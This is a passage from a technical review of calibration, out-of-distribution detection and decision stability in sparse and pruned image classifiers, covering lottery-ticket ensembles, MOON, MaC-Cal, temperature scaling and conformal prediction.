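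They tested this explanation on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the training data, about 95% of the birds appear in front of a matching background. On test images with the wrong background, the robust ensemble had an ECE of 19.96%, compared with 24.89% for an ordinary ensemble of tickets. On images with a matching background, the difference was less than one percentage point.

### Results of the robust ensemble

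At a total sparsity of 91%, the ensemble had a much lower ECE than the alternatives, both on clean images and on the corrupted versions, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50: accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted | CIFAR-100, ResNet-101: accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 94.82% | 5.87% | 19.63% | 76.40% | 16.89% | 35.32% |
| One ticket | 94.20% | 3.97% | 17.82% | 75.05% | 14.62% | 30.60% |
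| CigL | 92.39% | 5.06% | 21.04% | 76.40% | 9.30% | 25.86% |
| Sup-tickets | 94.52% | 3.30% | 17.80% | 78.28% | 10.20% | 24.99% |
| Three tickets, equal importance | 94.70% | 2.51% | 15.73% | 75.69% | 9.02% | 24.22% |
| Three tickets, robust training | 94.60% | 0.70% | 10.92% | 74.68% | 1.20% | 14.28% |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative because both ensembles have three tickets and the same number of weights. Robust training reduced ECE from 9.02% to 1.20% on CIFAR-100 but lowered accuracy by one point. For an ensemble of dense networks, it reduced ECE only from 9.11% to 8.23%.

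Sapkota and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.39% for CigL on CIFAR-10, lower than the 94.56% that Lei and colleagues reported in the original paper at almost the same sparsity. CigL may therefore have been poorly tuned in this comparison, which would help explain why it fell behind Sup-tickets.

The robust ensemble's advantage shrinks when each ticket has more weights. At a total sparsity of 85%, its ECE on CIFAR-100 was 4.90% instead of 1.20%. The number and size of the tickets matter even at the same total sparsity. On CIFAR-10, five tickets with 3% of the weights each had an ECE of 0.84%, compared with 1.71% for three tickets with 5% each.

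Temperature scaling brings a single ticket close to the robust ensemble's calibration. The scaled ticket had an ECE of 0.96% on CIFAR-10 and 1.72% on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.70% and 1.20% for the ensemble. It was also 1.2 and 1.6 points less accurate than the ensemble, but part of this gap arose because Sapkota and colleagues withheld a fifth of the training images to fit the temperature, which lowered the ticket's accuracy by 0.8 and 2.0 points. The temperature is a single number and can be fitted with far fewer images.

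To test the detection of unknown inputs, they mixed known test images with images of house numbers and rejected every image below a confidence threshold. They measured the F-score, which combines the share of unknown images rejected with the share of rejected images that are unknown. The robust ensemble had the highest F-score across the thresholds they tested. This is weaker evidence than a higher AUROC would be, because a network with lower confidence on all inputs can have a higher F-score at a given threshold without separating known from unknown inputs any better. They also used only one set of unknown images.

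At 85% sparsity, the three ResNet-50 tickets together need 1.31 billion operations per image, about a third of the dense network's 4.14 billion. The savings during training are much smaller because Edge-popup stores and updates a score for every weight of the dense network, including those outside the mask.

### Sparse ensembles and shared layers

Sparse ensembles predate their use in robust training. In *Deep Ensembling with No Overhead for Either Training or Testing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) built them either by training several sparse networks separately or by saving several networks from one long sparse training run, changing the mask between saves. They report that sparse ensembles can beat an ensemble of dense ResNet-50s on ImageNet with about a fifth of the training computation.

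*NeuroTrails* (2025) reduces computation further by sharing the early layers. The network then splits into several heads, each with its own starting weights and mask. RigL updates the masks in both the shared layers and the heads. For each image, the shared layers run once, and the network averages the heads' outputs.

The paper compares these designs using a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Computation per image is relative to a single dense network:

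| Network | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ECE | Computation | ImageNet: accuracy | ECE | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single dense network | 79.8% | 0.086 | 1.00 | 76.1% | 0.039 | 1.00 |
| Dense ensemble | 83.3% | 0.042 | 3.00 | 77.5% | 0.031 | 4.00 |
| Sparse ensemble, separate runs | 83.3% | 0.018 | 1.01 | 78.3% | 0.060 | 1.12 |
| Sparse ensemble, one run | 82.6% | 0.036 | 1.17 | 77.7% | 0.064 | 1.78 |
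| NeuroTrails, three heads | 83.8% | 0.044 | 0.47 | 78.1% | 0.038 | 0.67 |

Ensembles of sparse networks from separate runs had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet both kinds of sparse ensemble had a higher ECE than the single dense network. One possible reason is that averaging raises accuracy and lowers confidence, so an ensemble can become under-confident if its members were only slightly over-confident. We cannot check this without the mean confidence.

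NeuroTrails had about half the dense network's ECE on CIFAR-100 but almost the same ECE on ImageNet. Its main advantage is accuracy for a given amount of computation. On Tiny ImageNet, a version with five heads was 4.4 points more accurate than a dense network, but ECE fell only from 0.121 to 0.115. On CIFAR-100, NeuroTrails trained for 450 epochs and each dense network for 250, so longer training may explain some of the gain.

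The savings are smaller in practice than in theory. The 80% sparse version with three heads needs less than half the operations of the single dense network, but on an ordinary processor, using software that can skip zeros, it handled 26 images per second while the dense network handled 56. At 95% sparsity, the three-head version reached 52 images per second, with an accuracy of 83.05%.

More disagreement between heads did not always improve accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was highest when the heads' predictions conflicted on 14.6% of test images, and slightly lower at 16.0%. The paper suggests that very different predictions can prevent the heads from agreeing on the right class. The robust ensemble is based on the idea that disagreement between members helps, and this result qualifies that idea, at least for accuracy.

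### Random masks in a dense classifier

Random masks can also calibrate a network that stays dense. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* introduces MaC-Cal, which masks only the classifier, the last part of a network, which turns internal features into logits:

1. Train a dense network as usual.
2. Freeze all layers up to the classifier, and replace the classifier with a new one that has two small layers.
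3. Train the new classifier for another 40 epochs under random masks, updating only the weights that the current mask keeps.
4. After each epoch, adjust the probability q of keeping a weight.
5. Use the full classifier, without a mask, for predictions.

The adjustment compares the mean confidence on the training data, Conf, with the accuracy, Acc:

$$q_t = q_{t-1} + \text{clip}\bigl(\text{Conf}_t - \gamma\,\text{Acc}_t,\; -\eta_t,\; \eta_t\bigr).$$

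The factor γ, between 0 and 1, is included because accuracy on training data usually overstates accuracy on new data. The clip function limits each change to at most η_t, which shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001 during training. Excess confidence therefore leads MaC-Cal to keep more weights, which may seem backwards. A plausible reason is that the final classifier uses all its weights at once. If many were missing during training, using them all together afterwards can make the logits too large.

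On CIFAR-100, MaC-Cal reduced the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 17.85% to 1.44%. The comparison included 15 other methods but not temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found to be about as effective on the same type of network and dataset. MaC-Cal also requires more training, although this took only about 5% more time for ResNet-50.

In a step-by-step test on CIFAR-100, the random masks alone produced only a small part of the improvement. (The table names a "ResNet59", but its values match those for DenseNet-121, another convolutional network.) Masked retraining reduced ECE from 16.04% to 13.11%, restricting updates to the active weights then cut it to 2.94%, and the remaining changes brought it down to 1.73%. The large effect of the restriction is puzzling, because a masked weight does not affect the loss and so already has a gradient of zero. The restriction may have helped by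 stopping weight decay or leftover momentum from earlier steps from changing the masked weights.

MaC-Cal has not been tested on sparse networks. Since it retrains only the classifier, an engineer could in principle apply it to a network trained with RigL, but the new classifier would be dense.

### Cost, accuracy, calibration and detection

The studies used different networks, datasets and baselines. The following table therefore gives changes relative to each method's own baseline:

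| Method and baseline | Computation per input | Accuracy | ECE | Detection of unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CigL, compared with RigL (ResNet-50, CIFAR-10) | Same as RigL | +0.7 to +1.1 points | −16% to −48% | Not measured |
| Monte Carlo dropout, compared with RigL at 80–95% sparsity (ResNet-50, CIFAR-10) | One pass per random mask | −0.1 to −0.6 points | −24% to −76% | Not measured |
| Robust ensemble at 85% sparsity, compared with a dense network (ResNet-101, CIFAR-100) | About a third | −0.5 points | −71% | Higher F-score on house numbers |
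| NeuroTrails, compared with a dense network (Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100) | 0.37 to 0.47 times | +4.0 to +4.1 points | −49% to −52% | Not measured |
| MaC-Cal, compared with a dense network (DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100) | About the same | −0.2 points | −89% | AUROC +0.4 points (average over several networks) |

The ECE percentages cannot be used to rank the methods, because the starting points differ. Dense networks on CIFAR-100 start with an ECE of up to 17%, which leaves more room for improvement than RigL's 4% to 6% on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling is also a strong baseline for all of the methods, since it adds almost no computation and leaves accuracy unchanged. The case for CigL and NeuroTrails is stronger when accuracy matters too. Monte Carlo dropout makes sense only if the system can run several forward passes and the network is not extremely sparse.

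There is little evidence on how these remedies affect the detection of unknown inputs. Only the MaC-Cal study reports AUROC, and its networks are dense. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, MaC-Cal raised AUROC from 88.07% to 88.91%. A competing method that gradually freezes layers during training reached 91.53%, although its ECE was higher than MaC-Cal's on all four architectures tested.

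## Remedies that change the loss, the labels or the output

Some remedies change the training loss, the labels or the trained network's probabilities without changing the mask. Lei and colleagues (2024) propose a loss that should make sparse networks less confident on unknown inputs. Older methods soften or blend the labels, and temperature scaling rescales the logits after training.

### MOON's extra output and loss

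The new method, MOON, gives a classifier with K classes one more output. Its probability, p_{K+1}, should grow when the network does not know the answer. No training example carries the label "unknown", so ordinary training would simply push this probability towards zero. MOON therefore changes the loss for every example that the network misclassifies. If y is the true class,

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log p_y & \text{if the prediction is correct,} \\[4pt] -\left(1+\dfrac{w}{1+w\,p_{K+1}}\right)\log p_y & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

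The usual loss for a wrong prediction is multiplied by a factor of up to 1 + w, which shrinks as p_{K+1} grows. If w = 1 and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.2 and a wrong class 0.8, the factor is 2 and the loss is 3.22. Moving 0.5 of the probability from the wrong class to "unknown" lowers confidence in the wrong answer from 0.8 to 0.3, the factor to 1.67 and the loss to 2.68. Moving the 0.5 to the true class instead would lower the loss much further, to 0.36.

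Early in training almost every prediction is wrong, and a large w would draw the network's attention to hard examples before it has learned the easy ones. For CIFAR-10, MOON runs as follows:

1. For the first five of 100 epochs, keep w at zero, which gives the ordinary loss.
2. During these epochs, average the quantity (1 − p_{K+1})L over the training examples and divide it by 64 to obtain a starting value for w. An average of 1.28 gives w = 0.02.
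3. Raise w by the same amount after every epoch until it reaches 1 at the end of training.
4. Average the weights from the last 20 epochs into one network. RigL has stopped changing the mask by then, so the average keeps its sparsity.

On the CIFAR datasets, training took 4% to 5% longer than with plain RigL. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Lei and colleagues estimate 6.8% more computation, mostly for updating the batch normalisation statistics of the averaged network.

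The loss encourages the "unknown" output less often than the example suggests. The example takes probability only from the wrong class, but raising one logit in a softmax takes probability from every other class, including the true one. Differentiating the loss shows that, while p_{K+1} is still close to zero, training raises the "unknown" logit only if

$$-\log p_y > \frac{1+w}{w^2}.$$

This requires a true-class probability below 0.135 when w = 1, and below 0.47 when w = 2, the final value for CIFAR-100. In all other cases, "unknown" can gain probability only because the wrong classes lose theirs. Correct predictions always lower the "unknown" logit.

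### Hard images in place of unknown ones

Some methods for OOD detection train on a collection of unknown images. MOON uses misclassified training images in their place. This works only if the unknown images resemble the misclassified ones in the network's internal features. Lei and colleagues argue that unknown images with very different features are easy to detect anyway, but a softmax classifier can be almost certain about an input far from all its training data.

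The mathematical argument for MOON has another gap. In a small region of feature space where two classes overlap, Lei and colleagues find that training with the ordinary loss leads the model to predict each class with a probability equal to its share of the examples. Calibration requires these probabilities, but Lei and colleagues treat them as a severe failure.

In the proof for MOON, the probability of class 2 is one minus that of class 1, which leaves no probability for the third output, "unknown". The proof then assumes that this third output is large enough to close the gap between confidence and accuracy. It shows that a large "unknown" probability would lower confidence, but not that training produces one.

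### Detection with MOON

The experiments are more persuasive. With the confidence itself (MSP) as the score, MOON improved RigL's average AUROC at every sparsity tested on CIFAR-10. At 95% sparsity, far-OOD AUROC rose from 88.19% to 91.62%, and far-OOD FPR-95 fell from 64.28% to 54.70%. The AUROC improvement of "up to 8.4%" in the paper's abstract is a relative figure for house numbers at 95% sparsity, where AUROC rose 7.3 points, from 86.09% to 93.35%.

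Lei and colleagues also trained RigL networks with two methods designed for dense networks. LogitNorm rescales the logits to a fixed length during training, so the network cannot lower its loss by inflating them. VOS generates artificial outliers in the feature space and trains the network to tell them from known inputs. The far-OOD AUROC was:

| Training and score | 80% sparsity | 90% | 95% | 99% |
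|---|---|---|---|---|
| RigL, MSP | 90.88% | 90.03% | 88.19% | 84.49% |
| RigL with VOS, MSP | 90.19% | 90.53% | 89.01% | 84.69% |
| RigL with LogitNorm, MSP | 92.05% | 91.68% | 89.03% | 86.54% |
| RigL with MOON, MSP | 92.86% | 92.37% | 91.62% | 87.70% |
| RigL, nearest neighbour | 92.85% | 91.77% | 92.51% | 86.95% |
| RigL with MOON, nearest neighbour | 93.96% | 93.43% | 93.01% | 91.11% |

MOON has the highest average of the methods scored with MSP. LogitNorm achieves 59% to 71% of MOON's improvement at 80%, 90% and 99% sparsity, but only about a quarter at 95%. LogitNorm's improvement gives some support to the view that inflated logits are part of the problem. The comparison may favour MOON, because it includes weight averaging and the paper does not mention averaging for the other two methods.

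The nearest-neighbour rows are more useful to an engineer who already has a sparse network. Up to 95% sparsity, replacing MSP with the nearest-neighbour score brought plain RigL close to MOON with MSP, or above it, without any retraining. However, the system must store features of the training images and search them for every input. At 95% sparsity, MOON improved the MSP result by 3.4 points but the nearest-neighbour result by only 0.5, so at that sparsity it seems to improve how the output layer uses the features more than the features themselves.

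MOON also improved calibration. With SET on CIFAR-10, it lowered ECE from 0.035 to 0.020 at 95% sparsity and from 0.025 to 0.008 at 99%. Accuracy rose by about one point at both sparsities. If the networks were over-confident in every bin, roughly two thirds of these reductions came from higher accuracy and the rest from lower confidence.

There is less evidence on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, Lei and colleagues compared MOON with DAC, an earlier method that uses an extra output to abstain on wrongly labelled examples. MOON had a lower ECE (0.058 compared with 0.087) and a higher AUROC on five of the six sets of unknown images. On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 with RigL at 90% sparsity and tested it on six sets of unknown images. A bar chart shows a higher AUROC and a lower FPR-95 with MOON on almost all of them, but they don't report the numbers.

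Weight averaging is a more plausible cause of the ImageNet result than the new loss, which can hardly explain it. The final value of w was only 0.001, so by the end of training a wrong prediction counted at most 0.1% more than usual. Even at the start, w could be only about 0.1 for a network guessing among 1,000 classes, which is far too small for the loss to raise the "unknown" logit.

### Which parts of MOON matter

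Lei and colleagues removed MOON's three components one at a time. They label the resulting table CIFAR-100, but its accuracies, between 85% and 95%, match those of their CIFAR-10 networks and are far above their CIFAR-100 accuracy of about 78%.

| Version | 80%: ECE | 80%: accuracy | 95%: ECE | 95%: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new loss | 0.0272 | 94.68% | 0.0307 | 93.44% |
| Without the gradual increase of w | 0.0250 | 94.81% | 0.0308 | 93.26% |
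| Without weight averaging | 0.0296 | 92.97% | 0.0330 | 90.23% |
| Full MOON | 0.0218 | 94.77% | 0.0173 | 93.70% |

The new loss hardly changed accuracy but lowered ECE, so it evidently reduced confidence. Averaging added 1.8 points of accuracy at 80% sparsity and 3.5 points at 95%. Without averaging, accuracy was below that of networks trained with plain SET, which reached 94.03% and 92.56%. The new loss may therefore lower accuracy slightly, and averaging may restore it.

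For detection, a second set of tests weakened each component in a network with 95% sparsity:

| Version | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RigL | 86.67% | 88.19% |
| Full MOON | 88.71% | 91.62% |
| Final w of 0.00001 instead of 1 | 85.76% | 87.76% |
| w at zero for one epoch instead of five | 85.17% | 87.97% |
| Averaging over 10 epochs instead of 20 | 85.84% | 88.16% |
| Averaging over 2 epochs instead of 20 | 84.77% | 86.76% |

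Every weakened version in the table did slightly worse than plain RigL. It is surprising that averaging over 10 epochs instead of 20 removed the whole benefit, especially as Cheng and colleagues found that averaging contributed only a little to detection in lottery tickets.

Some of these differences may be chance. Two of the paper's tables include a final w of 0.5 with otherwise identical settings, but the far-OOD AUROC is 89.35% in one and 90.18% in the other. Detection also does not improve steadily with w. A final value of 0.001 gave a far-OOD AUROC of 89.41%, while 0.1 gave 85.76%. Lei and colleagues write that simple tuning can find a suitable value, but tuning for detection requires unknown images, and MOON is supposed to work without them.

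### The same gains in dense networks

If MOON repaired damage that only sparsity causes, it should help sparse networks more than dense ones. An appendix to the 2024 paper reports results for a dense ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again with MSP:

| Network | Near-OOD AUROC | With MOON | Far-OOD AUROC | With MOON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 86.87% | 89.83% | 89.64% | 92.55% |
| RigL, 80% sparsity | 88.17% | 90.53% | 90.88% | 92.86% |
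| RigL, 95% | 86.67% | 88.71% | 88.19% | 91.62% |
| RigL, 99% | 81.84% | 84.43% | 84.49% | 87.70% |

With MOON, the dense network gained almost three points on both kinds of unknown image, about as much as the sparse ones did. MOON therefore barely narrowed the gap in far-OOD AUROC between the dense network and the 99% sparse one, which was 5.2 points without MOON and 4.9 points with it.

The dense figures without MOON come from the OpenOOD benchmark, so part of the dense gain may reflect a different training recipe. With the higher baselines in OpenOOD v1.5, the dense gain shrinks to about 1.8 points, still similar to the gain at 80% sparsity. MOON therefore looks like a general method for OOD detection that also works on sparse networks. Its success is not evidence that closed directions in weight space, or any other effect of sparsity, caused the poor detection.

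### Calibrating the dense network before pruning

Another option for lottery tickets is to change the dense network that determines the mask. Venkatesh and colleagues note that pruning keeps the largest weights, and they suspect that these weights also carry the greatest risk of over-confidence. They therefore expect a dense network trained to be better calibrated to yield a different and better mask.

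They tested five additions to dense training:

- Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog".
- Variance-weighted calibration runs each image through the network several times with random dropout. The more the predictions vary, the more the loss pulls them towards equal probabilities for all classes.
- Likelihood-weighted calibration, a new method, applies this pull at full strength to wrong predictions and more weakly to correct ones, in proportion to one minus the confidence.
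- Marginal distribution alignment penalises a network that predicts some classes too often on average.
- Normalised bin assignment, also new, penalises a network whose confidences do not spread evenly over the bins of the ECE.

The last of these aims for an even spread of predictions across the confidence bins. That would make a network with 95% accuracy under-confident, because a calibrated one should place most of its predictions in the highest bins.

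Venkatesh and colleagues then removed 20% of the weights per round and reset the remaining weights to their values after the first epoch. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the resulting tickets were 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary tickets. ECE, negative log-likelihood and the Brier score also improved at every sparsity, but the paper shows these results only as curves. Mixup and the two dropout-based methods helped most. The differences were marginal on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, where a small network was probably already well calibrated.

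The paper attributes the improvement to better masks, but it describes the extra losses as part of dense training and doesn't specify the loss for the later rounds. If the tickets also trained with these losses, the better calibration could come from that training. Combining a mask from a calibrated dense network with ordinary retraining would separate the two effects.

The largest gains, 10% to 12% in accuracy, came on images with severe fog, frost or snow. The tickets were trained on 9,000 corrupted images before classifying another 1,000 with the same corruption. The test therefore measures how well a mask suits new training data rather than how well a finished network classifies images with unexpected corruption. The approach also cannot be applied directly to RigL or SET, which have no dense network to calibrate.

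### Mixup and label smoothing

Label smoothing lowers the training target for the true class to slightly below 1. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and every other class 0.01. The loss is then lowest at a confidence of 0.91, so increasing the logits to push confidence on a training image above that level raises the loss. Mixup has a similar effect because it trains on blended images, most of which have no single correct class.

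Mixup and label smoothing are plausible remedies for inflated logits in sparse networks, but there is little direct evidence for RigL beyond the comparison with CigL in the 2023 paper by Lei and colleagues. Most of the detailed evidence comes from dense networks. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that both methods reduced over-confidence and that mixup generally reduced it most. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that label smoothing could reduce ECE about as well as temperature scaling.

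Neither method guarantees that confidence will match accuracy. At 80% sparsity, the RigL-trained ResNet-50 had 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If label smoothing of 0.1 brought its confidence on most test images to about 91%, it would be under-confident. The strength of the smoothing therefore has to suit the network's accuracy, which changes with sparsity.

Mixup can also leave a large calibration error. In *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025), a dense ResNet-50 trained with mixup had an ECE of 8.68% on CIFAR-100, and temperature scaling cut it to 2.14%. But *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) reports a case in which mixup alone had an ECE of 7.1%, while ordinary training with temperature scaling had 22.6%. The classes in that study overlap, and a single temperature cannot correct the errors of ordinary training on such data. A sparse network that has learned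 to separate its classes less well might have the same problem, but this needs testing.

### Temperature scaling as a baseline

A single temperature can correct much of a sparse network's over-confidence. The RigL-trained ResNet-50 at 95% sparsity had an accuracy of 93.2% on CIFAR-10 and a mean confidence of 98.2%, assuming it was over-confident in every bin. If all its predictions had the same confidence and only one rival class, a temperature of about 1.5 would lower the mean confidence to match the accuracy. Real predictions vary, but the correction can still work well, as it did for the single lottery tickets of Sapkota and colleagues.

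Pruning can also make confidence too low, and correcting this requires a temperature below one. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) deleted whole layers from a decision model and fitted the temperature on eight synthetic datasets before testing it on a ninth. With six layers deleted, ECE fell from 39.2% to 2.8%, compared with 5.9% for the full model. The fitted temperature was 0.24, which turns a confidence of 0.62 into 0.89 when there are two possible answers.

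Fitting the temperature does not require labels if the full model is still available. *Sirius-Tiamat* also fitted it by matching the pruned model's probabilities to the full model's, which gave an ECE of 3.6%. This is useful when labelled data are scarce, though a badly calibrated full model would be a poor target.

With twelve layers deleted, ECE was still 28.4% after fitting. The model's decisions had changed too much for rescaling its logits to restore them.

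*Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) found a similar progression in a model that predicts traffic collisions from video. Removing units from its MLP layers first compressed the scores. Platt scaling, which fits an offset as well as a scale, reduced ECE from 0.236 to 0.064. Stronger pruning also made the model worse at ranking dangerous scenes above harmless ones, which rescaling the scores cannot fix.

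Temperature scaling also has little or no effect on how inputs rank by confidence. If a sparse network is as confident in its errors as in its correct answers, or as confident on unknown images as on known ones, temperature scaling will not fix the problem.

A correction that uses more information than the confidence score can sometimes separate right answers from wrong ones better. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* tested models on yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. After pruning parts of the image representation, most errors were "no" answers about objects that were present. A logistic correction that also used the predicted answer could lower the confidence of "no" relative to "yes". It raised the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to at least 0.81 for every pruning method, including one that started at 0.674. The correction has no direct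 counterpart for open-ended answers, as the study notes. A pruned image classifier that makes most of its errors in a few classes might benefit from a similar correction for each class.

Accuracy is the wrong measure for such corrections. *Using deep learning for predicting cleansing quality of colon capsule endoscopy images* (2026) applied a variant of temperature scaling to pruned classifiers and reported higher accuracy on external data. A single positive temperature cannot change the predicted class, so the gain must have come from something else, and it does not show that the confidence became more reliable.

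A temperature also needs to be refitted after pruning. In the study of visual tokens, reusing the unpruned model's temperature raised ECE from below 0.01 to about 0.04 for two pruning methods. Kim points out that a sparse network that needs its own temperature is no longer a simple replacement for the dense one.

Even a newly fitted temperature may fail when the inputs change. It corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on the data used to fit it, but corruption can widen that gap. For the single CIFAR-10 ticket of Sapkota and colleagues, confidence exceeds accuracy by four points on clean images and by 18 points on corrupted ones, so a temperature fitted to the clean images is unlikely to remove the larger gap. If a network is under-confident on clean images, temperature scaling raises its confidence, which can worsen calibration when corruption lowers accuracy. This may explain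 why the dense EVA model's ECE under severe corruption rose after temperature scaling.

*Sirius-Tiamat* shows that a temperature can transfer to new data, but all nine of its main datasets were synthetic, so the change in the data may have been mild. A stricter test would fit a sparse network's temperature on clean images, measure its ECE at each level of corruption, and do the same for a dense network with its own temperature. If the network is likely to be used on data that differ from its training data, it is safer to fit the temperature on a sample that includes such differences.

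## Decisions that depend on confidence after a dense network is replaced

Many systems accept predictions whose confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a person for review. Engineers choose the threshold for a specific network, then plan staffing and safety checks around that threshold. If they replace a dense network with a sparse one of equal accuracy and keep the threshold, the system may accept different cases.

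### An unchanged threshold

Kim tested this with image classifiers in 2026. For each dense network, Kim chose the confidence threshold that sends the least confident 10% of validation images to review. Kim then used the same threshold for the sparse replacement.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a lottery ticket at 80% sparsity was only 0.14 percentage points less accurate than the dense network. The two networks assigned different labels to 4.8% of the test images, and the decision to accept or review the prediction changed for 8.5%.

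These changes can go unnoticed because they run in both directions. If the ticket also sends 10% of images to review, about 4.2% of all images move from review to acceptance and as many move the other way. The reviewers' workload stays the same, but the system now accepts about 42% of the images that a person used to check. The real share may differ, because Kim's tables don't split the changes by direction. The tables also omit the error rate among accepted predictions, which would help show whether the changed decisions did any harm.

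Measuring calibration error would not have revealed the problem either. In separate runs with the same architecture, dataset and sparsity, the ticket's ECE differed from the dense network's by 0.01 percentage points.

Kim also pruned a pre-trained ConvNeXt to 50% sparsity for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The pruned network changed 9.7% of the decisions, even though it was 0.45 points more accurate than the dense network.

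The detection of unknown images also changed, but not consistently. On CIFAR-10 at 80% sparsity, with unknown images from SVHN, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, the AUROC was 0.861 for the dense network, 0.843 for the ticket and 0.860 for a network pruned in one shot and fine-tuned. Nine of STL-10's ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10, so unless Kim removed those images, a network could partly raise its score by rejecting classes it was trained on. In the separate runs, with only SVHN images as unknowns, the ticket's AUROC was 0.003 higher than the dense network's.

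To find better replacements, Kim trained several sparse networks and chose the one that behaved most like the dense network on validation data, comparing calibration, OOD detection, decisions and several other measures. At 80% sparsity, this selection reduced the overall difference in behaviour by about a tenth, but the share of changed decisions stayed at 8.5%. An engineer who needs stable decisions would have to select networks directly for how few decisions they change.

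### Identical labels with different decisions

Kim proves that even complete agreement on labels places no limit on the share of changed decisions. Take any dense classifier with K classes and a threshold τ between 1/K and 1. For any share α from 0% to 100%, there is another classifier that gives every input the same label but changes the decision for exactly that share of inputs. The proof constructs it:

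1. Pick any group of inputs that makes up the share α.
2. Reverse the dense network's decision for the inputs in this group, and keep it for all others.
3. Give every input that should be accepted a confidence above τ, and every input that should be reviewed a confidence between 1/K and τ.
4. Assign this confidence to the label the dense network chose, and divide the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

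With ten classes and a threshold of 0.8, the confidences could be 0.9 and 0.5. Each other class then gets a probability of about 0.01 or 0.06, so the original label always wins. (In a finite test set of n images, α must be a multiple of 1/n.)

The theorem shows that accuracy, or even agreement on every label, doesn't prove that a threshold will still work. It describes a worst case and doesn't predict what a typical ticket will do. It applies to any replacement, sparse or dense.

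A second result shows where changed decisions come from. If c_D is the dense network's confidence on an input and c_S the sparse network's, then for every positive margin ε,

$$\text{changed decisions} \le \mathbb{P}\bigl(|c_D-\tau|\le\varepsilon\bigr) + \mathbb{P}\bigl(|c_S-c_D|>\varepsilon\bigr).$$

A decision can change only if the dense network's confidence was close to the threshold or if replacing the network changed the confidence by a large amount. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.80 and the dense network's confidence lies between 0.75 and 0.85 on 3% of inputs. If replacing the network changes the confidence by more than 0.05 on 6% of inputs, at most 9% of decisions change. When many inputs lie near the threshold, even small changes in confidence can change many decisions.

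Before a replacement, engineers can run both networks on recent inputs and count how often the decisions differ, which requires no labels. They could also choose a new threshold that sends 10% of the sparse network's predictions to review. This keeps the workload stable, but the cases sent to review may change, and Kim points out that the new threshold may need fresh testing and approval.

### Sparsity or retraining

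Kim did not measure how many decisions change between two dense networks trained from different random seeds, so sparsity may not account for all of the 8.5% of decisions that changed.

Earlier work on dense networks offers a rough way to estimate error without labels. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) compared pairs of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and found that they disagree about as often as they are wrong. The paper proves that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the averaged predictions of many such networks are calibrated. For example, when 80% of the networks choose a label and that label is right 80% of the time, a network that chooses it has a 20% chance of disagreeing with another network and the same chance of being wrong.

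According to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), test error is typically 1 to 1.3 times the rate of disagreement between networks that differ only in their initial weights or the order of the training data. Kim's dense networks had an error rate of about 5.5%, so two of them should disagree on roughly 4.2% to 5.5% of images. The ticket's 4.8% falls within this range, so it changes no more labels than one would expect from retraining a dense network. There is no comparable estimate for accept-or-review decisions.

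Kim's other results also suggest that retraining matters more than the missing weights. At 50% sparsity, tickets changed 8.3% of decisions, almost as many as at 80%. Further runs at 80% sparsity compared tickets and RigL with pruned networks that were fine-tuned at a low learning rate:

| Network | Accuracy relative to dense | Changed labels | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket | −0.16 points | 4.4% | 8.5% |
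| RigL | −0.16 points | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| One-shot pruning | −0.14 points | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Pruning in several stages | −0.07 points | 1.6% | 3.2% |

All four networks have the same share of zeros and nearly the same accuracy. The pruned networks start from the finished dense weights and change only a little, while the ticket and RigL train for 200 epochs from random values. In the earlier runs, which did not use the lower learning rate, one-shot pruning changed 6.9% of decisions.

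An engineer who wants to keep a threshold should therefore try pruning with gentle fine-tuning first. This advice may not apply to every network, because one-shot pruning changed more decisions than the ticket did on Imagenette (for ConvNeXt, 11.7% compared with 9.7%).

Quantisation, which compresses a network by storing its weights with fewer bits, has a similar effect. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, up to 21% of individual responses switched between biased and unbiased after quantisation, while the overall bias scores stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

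### Sets of labels with a guaranteed hit rate

A confidence threshold by itself promises nothing about how often accepted answers are right. Split conformal prediction offers a guarantee of a different kind. It returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability is the coverage. The procedure is:

1. Set aside labelled examples that played no part in training, pruning or tuning the network. (Papers call them the calibration set, a third use of the word.)
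2. For each of these examples, compute a score that is high when the network gives the true label a low probability, such as −log p.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1) × 0.9⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,024 examples, 1,025 × 0.9 is 922.5, so this is the 923rd smallest score.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and return all labels whose score is no higher than the 923rd.

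Suppose the 923rd score is 2.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.10. If the network gives a new image probabilities of 0.62 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog", 0.08 for "fox" and 0.05 for "wolf", it returns "cat" and "dog".

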